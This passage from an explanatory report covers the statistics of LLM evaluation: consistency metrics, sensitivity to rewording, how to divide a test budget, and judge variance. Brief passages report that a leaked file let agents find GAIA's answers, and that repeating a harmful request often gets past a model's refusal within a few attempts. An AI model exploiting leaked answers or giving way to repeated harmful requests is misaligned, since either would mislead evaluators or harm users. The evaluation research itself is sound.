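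Some of this contrast may come from the scales. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that starts at 0.69 can gain at most 0.31, and several components of the score were already near their maximum. Outcome consistency had more room to improve. It ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, or from about 0.44 to 0.84 after correcting for the bias that comes from using five runs.

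These figures come from the corrected version of the study. An early preprint scored every task without five identical outcomes as zero, because its formula divided one estimate of the variance by a smaller one, which led to a negative score that was then set to zero. A task with four successes in five runs now scores 0.36 instead of 0. The final version also removed three ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including a file that contained them.

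Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that weak models fail consistently. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds in 16.7% of runs and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, almost the same as an agent with 79.1% accuracy (0.81). The weaker agent's low accuracy alone guarantees a score of at least (2 × 0.167 − 1)², or 0.44. Its sequences of actions are the least consistent of all 15 agents. Outcome consistency depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it, so it makes sense to report outcome consistency alongside pass^k.

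The rewordings imitated hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The ratio of accuracy on reworded prompts to accuracy on the originals averaged 0.86 across the 15 agents on the tracker, and individual agents ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because τ-bench allows few valid sequences of actions, while an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start an entirely different web search.

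Some rewordings changed more than the phrasing. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. A sample rewording asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital. The ratio can also hide changes on individual tasks, since an agent that fails ten tasks it had passed and passes ten it had failed still scores 1.

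Rabanser and colleagues found it counterintuitive that agents coped well with technical faults (the average ratio was 0.97) but were sensitive to wording. The fault test may have been too easy. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, but in the published pseudocode the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would therefore reach the agent as failures.

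The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one set of tools and supporting software for each, and it used a language model to judge safety violations. Because it tested at temperature zero, it may overestimate the consistency of products that sample at random.

### Does one run show whether a model refuses?

Safety tests often send each harmful request once and record whether the model refuses. Larsen tested this practice on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the 876 requests received more than one label across the 20 combinations.

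For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also measured how often the label from one run, and the majority label from three runs, matched the most common label from all five seeds at the same temperature.

| Temperature | One run matches | Majority of three runs matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

A single run looks adequate at temperature 0 but mislabels about one request in ten at temperature 1. The true error rates are probably higher, because each run counts towards the majority verdict it is compared with. If a model chose between two labels by coin flip, one run would still match the majority of five about 69% of the time.

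The majority label is also a poor target for a safety test. If a model refuses a request four times and complies once, the majority label is "refuse", but a user who asks repeatedly will probably get the harmful answer. Larsen examined the 454 request-model pairs in which the model complied at least once. For half of them, the expected number of attempts before the model complied was two or fewer.

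Not all of the instability is dangerous. Of the 112 requests that Larsen classed as related to copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs had the same label. Many changes were between refusal and partial compliance, and counting partial compliance as refusal reduced the average share of requests with changing labels from 24.9% to 11.4%.

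The labels changed for 81 requests at temperature zero, and the judge caused the change for at least nine of them. At that temperature, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled the responses to nine of these requests inconsistently. The tests cover only small models, so the percentages may not apply to the much larger ones in most commercial products.

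### Is more consistency always better?

For creative work, where users may want variety, Rabanser and colleagues say evaluators can leave out measures that conflict with an application's purpose. A tool that writes bedtime stories should produce a new plot on every run, so a high share of distinct outputs is good. Every story should still suit a young child, so pass^k is as useful for that requirement as it is in customer service.

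A more fundamental objection is that better models will make consistency tests unnecessary, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this would be true of a perfectly accurate agent, but note that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have similar means but very different pass^20, which supports this reply.

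The objection becomes stronger as accuracy rises. At a mean accuracy of 80%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.80, but at 99% it is between 0.95 and 0.99. A deployer who cares about only a few runs of each task would learn little from measuring pass^5 at that accuracy. Over 100 runs, though, a system with 99% accuracy could have a pass^100 anywhere from 0.37, if it fails 1% of customers on every topic, to 0.99, if it fails every customer on 1% of topics.

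## Measuring consistency across rewordings

To see what happens when customers phrase the same request differently, an evaluator rewords each request, runs every version and compares the results. Running one wording many times can't show this. If the results differ, the model may be sensitive to wording, but the rewording may also have changed the question, or the scoring rule may have missed a correct answer in an unfamiliar form.

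### What gets reworded

An evaluator can reword the deployer's instructions, for example by replacing "Keep your answers short" with "Answer briefly". They can also change only the formatting, such as by separating example exchanges with line breaks instead of commas, or reword the user's request, such as by replacing "Cancel my subscription" with "End my plan".

If one version of the instructions or formatting does badly, the deployer can switch to a better one and keep it. Sensitivity to instructions therefore mainly makes it harder to compare candidate prompts, because one prompt may score higher due to a lucky phrase. After launch, the model's outputs can still vary with the wording of requests.

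Consistency results for one part of a prompt may not apply to another. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found that the template around a question typically affects the scores of possible next tokens more than the question itself does. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, reports that prompts with higher average scores were also more stable when their style changed. A deployer who picks the best-scoring instructions may therefore also get some stability, but this is little evidence of how the system handles reworded requests.

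### Writing rewordings and checking their meaning

Most researchers use a language model to write the rewordings, because a test can need thousands of them. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to restructure each question, for example by reordering its clauses, or to make its tone formal, casual or polite. They discarded versions that shared more than 80% of their words with the original. They kept the remaining versions only if GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini both labelled them as equivalent in meaning to the original and another model found that the version and the original implied each other. Human annotators compared 1,072 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict on 97% to 98% of them.

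Even a small share of faulty rewordings matters if a test counts only the questions that a model gets right in every wording. Suppose each question has seven rewordings, and 2.5% of all rewordings change the meaning. About 16% of questions (1 − 0.975⁷) then have at least one faulty version, and a sensible answer to that version may count as a failure.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) replaces medical terms with supposed synonyms that have similar embeddings, but this weak check lets errors through. In one example, "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body, becomes "stethoscope". The two words appear in similar contexts, but the substitution turns "auscultation was normal", a finding about a patient, into "stethoscope was normal", a statement about equipment. A faulty rewording can also make a task easier, as in the Princeton study, where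 one gave away the name of a capital city.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser standard. It accepts any change that leaves the correct answer the same and removes no information needed to find it. This allows typos and missing spaces, which are common in real messages. In the samples checked, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information.

Strict checks also have a drawback. Rewordings written by a language model tend to be fluent, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that such standardised language may be easier for models to handle. A test that uses only polished rewordings could miss failures that occur when users write in a hurry.

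### From formatting to the worst wording

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied formatting details such as capital letters, spaces and separators, and found that performance could vary by up to 76 points, according to *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Mizrahi and colleagues tested reworded instructions with 20 models, 39 tasks and over 6.5 million test cases. They found that a different phrasing could change which model ranked higher, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

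*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures consistency across rewordings of full user requests. GPT-4 wrote ten rewordings of each request, and people reviewed and corrected them. A judge then compared each answer from the tested model with one from GPT-4 Turbo and estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better. The table shows the results for Llama-2-70B-chat using only the worst or the best wording of each request.

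| Wordings tried per request | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 21.0% | 37.3% |
| 5 | 14.0% | 47.6% |
| 11 | 9.4% | 54.9% |

The worst score depends heavily on how many wordings the evaluator tries, and it was still falling at 11 wordings. Random variation in the outputs or the judge's verdicts would produce the same pattern, because the lowest of several noisy scores falls as the evaluator adds more scores. Worst-case scores from different numbers of wordings therefore aren't comparable, and they don't separate the effect of wording from noise.

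Cao and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which wording would be worst. The worst wordings were almost never the same for all seven models they tested, so a deployer can't rely on a general list of phrasings to avoid. When they asked Llama-2-70B-chat which of two wordings would help it give a better answer, it chose correctly 53% of the time.

Cao and colleagues averaged Llama-2-70B-chat's token probabilities over all 11 wordings of each request, so that every wording led to the same answer. This raised the model's worst score from 9% to 31%, slightly above its previous average, but multiplied the computation required. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the same method reduced the average score from 24% to 17%.

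### Is the model sensitive, or the scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to rewording comes from how researchers score answers. Many multiple-choice tests use likelihood scoring, which counts the listed option that the model finds most probable as its choice, without having the model write an answer. Other tests search the output for a fixed pattern such as "Answer: B". Either method can miss a correct answer that the model would express differently.

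Hua and colleagues gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions and answer format. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the accuracy of the open model Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge scored written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The rankings of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between versions rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

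*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau et al., 2026) provides further evidence against likelihood scoring. It compares a model trained on English text with one trained on a Spanish translation of that text, so the training texts contained the same facts. On easy science questions, likelihood scoring put the English model 5.3 points ahead. When the models wrote their answers instead, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

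The same problem affects a recent result from Su and colleagues, who tried 30 different characters as the separator between example questions in a prompt. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, varied by 18 to 29 points for three small open models, which they scored by likelihood. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 33% with a question mark to 79% with "@". To score GPT-4o, the software looked for a letter from A to D at the start of the output or after a phrase such as "the answer is". The score alone doesn't show whether the question mark led GPT-4o to choose more wrong answers or to put the right letter where the software didn't look.

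A deployer can often fix this kind of problem by editing the prompt. When Su and colleagues added a line naming the separator, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on the original and five rewordings of each question. On average, models gave more than one answer across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions. On MMLU, 28 models did worse with rewordings than with the original wording and only one did better. Some of the decline could come from the scoring, which took each model's most probable next token as its answer, or from faulty rewordings, since the researchers hadn't yet checked them by hand. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may also have memorised the original questions during training.

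Alkaeed's healthcare results are weaker evidence. Restructured sentences reduced GPT-3.5's share of valid responses from 99.2% to 94.2%, but the test used only 100 samples, and the models are now old. Several of its measures rate how similar texts are, and Alkaeed acknowledges that such measures can miss a negation. That weakness and the doubtful synonyms make it impossible to tell how often a harmless rewording would change medical advice.

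Romanou and colleagues make a stronger case that the sensitivity is real, because they tested newer models that wrote out the letter of their answer, so likelihood scoring can't explain the drops in accuracy. They report how far accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Changes to individual words, such as typos and extra spaces, lowered accuracy by up to 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4 points for Claude but 5.7 for GPT-5. Random variation may have enlarged these drops, because the researchers ran each version once and picking the worst of several noisy results exaggerates the loss.

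Hua and colleagues' evidence also has a gap, because they mainly measured how much average accuracy varied, and a stable average can hide changes on individual questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the wording decides the result on 270 of them like a coin flip. The gains and losses mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the average is only about 0.8 percentage points. In Hua and colleagues' check, human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests. For 73% of the questions, the answers to all 12 versions were right or all were wrong. For the other 27%, the result depended on the version. On GPQA Diamond, a very difficult science test, only 52% of the questions had the same result across all versions.

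*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compares original and reworded versions of 262 prompts that ask a model which of two things to deal with first, such as a dog or a painting left out in the rain. For four models, rewording caused no statistically reliable change in how often they put the living being first. The paper cautions that this doesn't prove that arbitrary rewording has no effect.

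Hua and colleagues' results should reassure a deployer who uses sound scoring to compare the average accuracy of two models. The results are less reassuring for a customer with one question, because Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question itself, which customers word in different ways.

### The accessibility of a question

Faghih and colleagues define a question's accessibility, A, as the probability that the model succeeds on a randomly chosen wording of it. If the model succeeds on seven of ten wordings, the estimate of A is 0.7.

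They then plot a reliability curve, which gives the share of questions that reach each level of accessibility:

R(τ) = share of questions with A ≥ τ

At τ = 1, the curve shows the share of questions the model gets right in every wording, and just above τ = 0, the share it gets right in at least one. The area under the curve equals the mean accessibility, because a question with an accessibility of 0.7 counts towards the curve from τ = 0 to τ = 0.7.

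Access@k and Reliable@k are the counterparts of pass@k and pass^k when every attempt uses a randomly chosen wording:

Access@k = mean of 1 − (1 − A)^k

Reliable@k = mean of A^k

The table compares two imaginary models. The narrow model gets every wording right on 60% of the questions and every wording wrong on the rest. The broad model gets every wording right on 20% of the questions and half the wordings right on the other 80%.

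| Measure | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accessibility | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Questions right in at least half the wordings | 0.60 | 1 |
| Questions right in every wording | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Access@2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Reliable@2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Access@5 | 0.60 | 0.975 |
| Reliable@5 | 0.60 | 0.225 |

In each column, Access@2 and Reliable@2 add up to 1.20, or twice the mean. This is true of any model, because for a single question 1 − (1 − A)² + A² = 2A. Averaging over all questions gives:

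Access@2 + Reliable@2 = 2 × mean accessibility

If two models have the same mean, a lead in Access@2 must come with an equal deficit in Reliable@2.

For larger k, the sum is no longer fixed, but the models can still rank in opposite orders on Reliable@k and Access@k. The broad model's reliability curve is higher below τ = 0.5, and the narrow model's is higher above it. Faghih and colleagues prove that if two models have the same mean and their curves cross once in this way, the narrow model does at least as well on Reliable@k and no better on Access@k for every k.

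As with pass^k and pass@k, concentrating the same number of successes on fewer questions raises Reliable@k and lowers Access@k.

### What accessibility adds to accuracy

The researchers tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks, with a median of seven to ten wordings per question. On BFCL, a test of tool use, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B had nearly the same mean accessibility, but GPT-5.4-Mini scored 9.6 points higher on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points lower on Access@5. Qwen3 would suit a system that can check its answers and retry, while GPT-5.4-Mini would be better if the first answer has to be right.

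Among 118 pairs of models with means within 2 points of each other, Access@5 and Reliable@5 gave opposite rankings for 53%. This is less surprising than it sounds, because at k = 2 any difference between two models with exactly equal means must produce opposite rankings. Most of the reversals were also small, and the models differed by more than 2 points on both metrics in only 11 pairs.

For the median model, the result depended on the wording for 55% of questions on TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods), 37% on MMLU, and 20% to 24% on BFCL and two maths tests. The share was only 6% on SimpleQA, where most models failed most questions regardless of wording. For about 15% of TruthfulQA questions, the benchmark's own wording gave the opposite result to most of the other wordings.

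These shares grow as evaluators add wordings, for the same reason that Cao and colleagues' worst scores fell. Each added wording is another chance to fail, and later successes can't restore a perfect record. Reliable@5 avoids this problem if the evaluator computes it with the unbiased formula for pass^k, substituting wordings for runs. Its expected value is then the same whether the evaluator tests five wordings or ten.

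Ranking the models by accuracy on the original wording gave almost the same order as ranking them by mean accessibility, with a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.99. This fits the stable rankings that Lunardi and colleagues found. The correlation was only 0.56 to 0.85 between ranking the models by the share of questions they got right in every wording and ranking them by the share they got right in at least one.

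Accuracy can also understate the effect of changing a deployment setting. Turning on reasoning mode in six Qwen3 models lowered their average accuracy on MMLU by 3.0 points and the share of questions they got right in every wording by 10.9 points. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the same change raised accuracy by 3.3 points and that share by 7.8 points.

Some of the changes measured on individual questions are noise. Reasoning mode changed the estimated accessibility of 27% of GSM8K questions, but rerunning a model with nothing changed also altered it for 5.5% to 11.6% of questions, even with greedy decoding.

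### Rewording compared with resampling

Outputs vary between runs even when the wording stays the same, so Faghih and colleagues tested whether rewording adds to that variation. They gave 402 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K to GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4o, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. They could then compare pairs of answers to the same wording with pairs of answers to different wordings, under the same sampling settings.

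In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings of a question differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. The exception was Llama on SimpleQA, which got only about 1% of questions right, so any two of its answers were almost always both wrong.

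Faulty rewordings are unlikely to explain the TruthfulQA result. The annotators disagreed with the automatic check on 2% of the pairs from that benchmark. Even if all of those pairs contained a faulty rewording that reversed the result, they would add only about 4 points of disagreement, well below the 10.6-point gap. Hua and colleagues' objection also applies only weakly, because judges scored the factual answers and software that recognises equivalent expressions scored the maths.

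Spreading five attempts over five wordings, instead of repeating one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and reduced the chance that all five would succeed by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points. Both differences were statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations.

The direction of this effect follows from arithmetic. Suppose an assistant always handles "Cancel my subscription" correctly and always fails on "End my plan", and customers use the two equally often. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and repeats it five times has a 50% chance of seeing five successes. If five customers each choose their own wording, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. As with tasks of unequal difficulty, averaging the success rates and then raising the average to the power k never gives a higher figure than raising each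 rate to the power k and then averaging.

Testing with one repeated wording therefore overstates, on average, how reliable a system is for users who phrase the same request differently. A pass^k from such a test is best read as the reliability for users who all write the same message.

An evaluation can test several wordings of each question without more runs if it uses fewer questions. Faghih and colleagues simulated tests that used two wordings for each of half the questions, which takes as many runs as using one wording for every question. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, the estimates of mean accessibility, Access@2 and Reliable@2 were within 5 points of the full results in at least 95% of the simulations for every model.

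The size of the overstatement is harder to estimate for a particular product. None of the four models in the controlled comparison is among the newest, and all the questions were in English. The study also gave every wording equal weight, although real users use some much more often than others. If 95% of customers wrote "Cancel my subscription", which always worked, and 5% wrote "End my plan", which always failed, the probability that five customers would all succeed would be 0.95⁵, or 77%. Equal weights would give 3%, and testing only the common wording would give 100%. Deployers can estimate the weights from logs of real requests.

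## Dividing a test budget among questions, rewordings and repeats

An evaluator limited to 300 runs could ask 300 questions once each, 100 questions three times each, or 100 questions in three wordings each. The best choice depends on where the variation in the scores comes from and which average the evaluator wants to estimate.

### The four parts of the variance

Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. Suppose an evaluator writes every question in several styles, such as a polite full sentence, a short command and a hurried note with typos. Each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The variance of the scores then has four parts. The values below are invented, but their total of about 0.18 matches the variance for a model with 76% accuracy.

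| Part | What varies | Variance | Shrinks with the number of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Some questions are harder than others | 0.10 | questions |
| Wordings | Some styles do better on average over all questions | 0.0004 | wordings |
| Question-by-wording interaction | A style that helps on one question hurts on another | 0.03 | question-wording pairs |
| Repeats | The same wording succeeds on one run and fails on the next | 0.05 | runs |

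For a test with N questions, V wordings of each question and R runs of each wording, the variance of the average score is:

Var(average) = σ²_question / N + σ²_wording / V + σ²_interaction / (N × V) + σ²_repeat / (N × V × R)

The square root of this is the standard error, roughly how far the test's average tends to be from the true average. In about 95% of tests, the average is within two standard errors of the true one. The formula comes from generalizability theory, a standard method in educational measurement, where human examiners give the scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to apply it to language models that grade essays and other texts.

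### What 300 runs buy

The table gives each part's contribution in units of 0.0001, and the standard error in percentage points.

| Design | Questions | Wordings | Interaction | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one wording, three runs | 10.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 100 questions, three wordings, one run | 10.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 300 questions, one wording, one run | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
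| 300 questions, 100 in each of three wordings, one run | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Variation between repeats adds the same amount of error to every design because each has 300 runs. Asking the same 100 questions three times is the worst choice here because it doesn't reduce error from any other source. The last design does best because it uses a new question for every run and still spreads the runs over three styles.

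With only one wording, the standard error cannot fall below 2 points, the square root of 0.0004, however many questions the evaluator adds. With 3,000 questions it is still 2.1 points. Evaluators often miss this because they divide the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, which gives 0.8 points for the same 3,000 questions.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows the same effect in a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models' answers is better. In the simulation, language models judged the answers instead of people, and the target was the average over three judges and five wordings of their instructions. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained this target only 78% of the time, because more data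 narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

In the example, wording accounts for only 0.2% of the variance of a single score but 40% of the variance of the average over 300 questions in one wording. This part of the variance is hard to estimate from a few wordings. In Kishore's simulated data, four wordings gave an estimate of 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings.

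### Which average?

Whether the wording part counts as error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Statisticians call a factor random if the tested levels stand in for others that could have come up, and fixed if the tested levels are the only ones that matter. Users will phrase their requests in their own ways, so their wording is random. The system prompt is fixed if the deployer will ship exactly the text in the test. It is random if the deployer wants a general lesson, such as that telling the model to be brief makes it more accurate, because the tested sentence is then only one of many ways to ask for brevity.

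Questions can be random or fixed too. NIST AI 800-3, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a test (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the document.

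The 100 questions run three times in one wording have three different standard errors, depending on the target:

| Target | Parts that count as error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These questions in this wording | Repeats | 1.3 |
| All similar questions in this wording | Questions, interaction, repeats | 3.8 |
| All similar questions in all styles | All four | 4.3 |

The interaction still counts in the second row because another sample of questions might suit this wording better or worse.

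A deployer usually wants to know how one fixed system prompt will handle new requests in users' own words. The simplest test is to draw requests at random from real logs and keep their original wording. Each request then has its own wording, so the error due to wording shrinks as the sample grows and the 2-point floor disappears. With 300 logged requests run once each, the standard error in the example would be about 2.5 points. Before launch there are no logs, so the evaluator has to write the varied wordings.

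### When repeats are worth the money

If new questions are free, one run per question always gives the most precise average for a given number of runs. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, at a temperature of 0.3 for most models. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. A higher temperature would probably make repeats more useful.

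Zhou and colleagues also show that treating all 495 runs of a model as independent produced an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99 problems.

Good questions are rarely free, because someone has to write them and check the answers. For that case, Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per question:

R* = √[(σ²_repeat / σ²_question) × (cost of a question / cost of a run)]

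In the example with one fixed wording, the question and interaction parts combine to give 0.13. If a new question costs as much as 100 runs, R* is √(0.05 / 0.13 × 100), or about six.

Repeats also reduce error more when the evaluator compares two candidate prompts on the same questions. A hard question lowers both scores, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out, and the randomness of the runs makes up more of the remaining error. Suppose there are 100 questions, and the two prompts' true success rates on them have a correlation of 0.9. With one run per question, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 points, compared with 6.0 if each prompt had its own set of 100 questions. Using three runs per question instead of one lowers the error from 3.5 points to 2.4, a cut of 31%, but lowers the error of a single prompt's score by only 10%, from 4.2 points to 3.8.

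In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared models across many tests and found that the noise from repeats was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, a typical pair of models tested once on separate problems would have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Testing both on the same problems lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Two prompts for one model should have even more in common than two models do.

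*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an early guide to these methods for language models, warns against lowering the temperature to avoid running repeats. Its example uses true/false questions whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the question part of the variance is 1/12 and the repeat part is 1/6. At a temperature of zero, the model gets each question always right or always wrong, so the repeat part vanishes but the question part triples to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is unchanged, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

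Evaluators should also check that each repeat generates a new response. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), 99.8% of the repeated requests sent to judges through an online service initially returned stored copies of the first response, which made the variation between repeats appear to be zero.

### Why wording matters more in some tests

In Messing's test on MMLU, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and the wording of the prompt, including its interactions, accounted for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. In Messing's simulations with equal budgets, running each question three times in one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and wordings later. Asking each question once did well until all 200 questions had been used, after which only new wordings reduced the error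 further.

A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before the model reached an answer. Messing excluded this wording because it changed the answer format. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share from 2.7% to 70%. The share therefore depends heavily on which wordings the evaluator accepts as equivalent, and one faulty wording can outweigh everything else.

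Haase and colleagues report much larger effects in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. They counted the ideas and used an automatic scorer to rate their originality.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
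| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12% | 11% |

The results differ from those on MMLU mainly because some of Haase and colleagues' prompts changed the instructions as well as the wording. One told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. The four prompts with only minor changes, such as synonyms or typos, scored about the same as the original. The 36% is therefore mainly evidence that different instructions work differently, as a deployer comparing system prompts would hope. None of the prompts asked for more ideas, which probably explains why they had so little effect on the number of ideas.

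The study also had only one question, so its breakdown leaves out variance between questions, which makes every other share larger. Haase and colleagues divided up the variance of single outputs, while Messing divided up the variance of an average over 200 questions and several wordings and runs. The same data can give very different shares on these two bases, as the 0.2% and 40% in the example show. An evaluator therefore can't apply a percentage from either study to another product, and needs to run a small pilot with several questions, wordings and runs.

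### Judges add their own variance

When a judge scores the outputs, the formula needs more terms. Judges differ in how strict they are, and the resulting error shrinks only as the number of judges grows. They also disagree about particular answers, and the error from this shrinks as the number of judge-answer pairs grows.

Messing measured these parts of the variance on AILuminate, a safety test, using three judges and 141 responses from four models. Differences in how strict the judges were accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5% on its own, but 12.4% through its interaction with the judge, because a rewording made some judges stricter and others more lenient. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and the judges disagreed mostly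 over the few borderline responses.

In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored these sources were 53% to 70% smaller than the correct ones. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the projected error on the safety test by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cut the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the original design. Three is a small number of judges for estimating how much judges vary in general, but the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of them.

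*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect from rewording the judge's instructions. The study tested five judge models on a range of tasks, such as rating dialogues or checking answers against a source, using the original instructions and four rewordings for each task. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. At a temperature near zero, kappa was 0.89 for identical reruns. Across rewordings it fell to 0.24 overall, though it averaged 0.40 in the breakdown by task and judge. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

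This is compatible with Messing's small wording part, because kappa compares verdicts on individual answers. If a rewording changes ten verdicts from "yes" to "no" and ten others from "no" to "yes", agreement falls but the average stays the same. In the formula, the interaction is large and the wording part is small. Subasic and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because on three datasets the original wording's correlation with human scores was within 0.02 of the best wording's.

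Some rewordings may also have changed the task. The criterion is "understandable" in one version and "clear and easy to comprehend", a stricter standard, in another. Sampling can lower agreement as much as rewording can, since kappa for identical reruns was only 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7.

Averaging over the five wordings raised the correlation with human scores on all three datasets, from 0.42–0.49 to about 0.54. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that part of such gains may come from judging each answer five times, but they didn't test whether five runs of one wording would do as well.

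When comparing candidate prompts, a judge that is equally strict with all of them does little harm because its strictness cancels out, but a judge that favours one candidate's style can bias the result. Anand estimated this effect from 350,000 judgments of 42 systems, each a combination of a model and a prompt, on four sets of questions. Even with unlimited questions, the smallest difference that a test with a single judge could reliably detect was 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5, which is larger than the median improvement of 0.28 points in the published papers Anand checked. These limits come from a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and six current judges agreed with each other considerably more.

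Asking the judge which of two answers is better, instead of asking for a score, almost removed the problem in Anand's data. But a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can cancel this out by running every comparison in both orders.

Adding judges doesn't help with a bias they all share. When Kishore gave three simulated judges the same preference for long answers, the reliability figures still looked excellent, and only a comparison with human ratings revealed the bias.

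### Why the best design for the average can miss the tail

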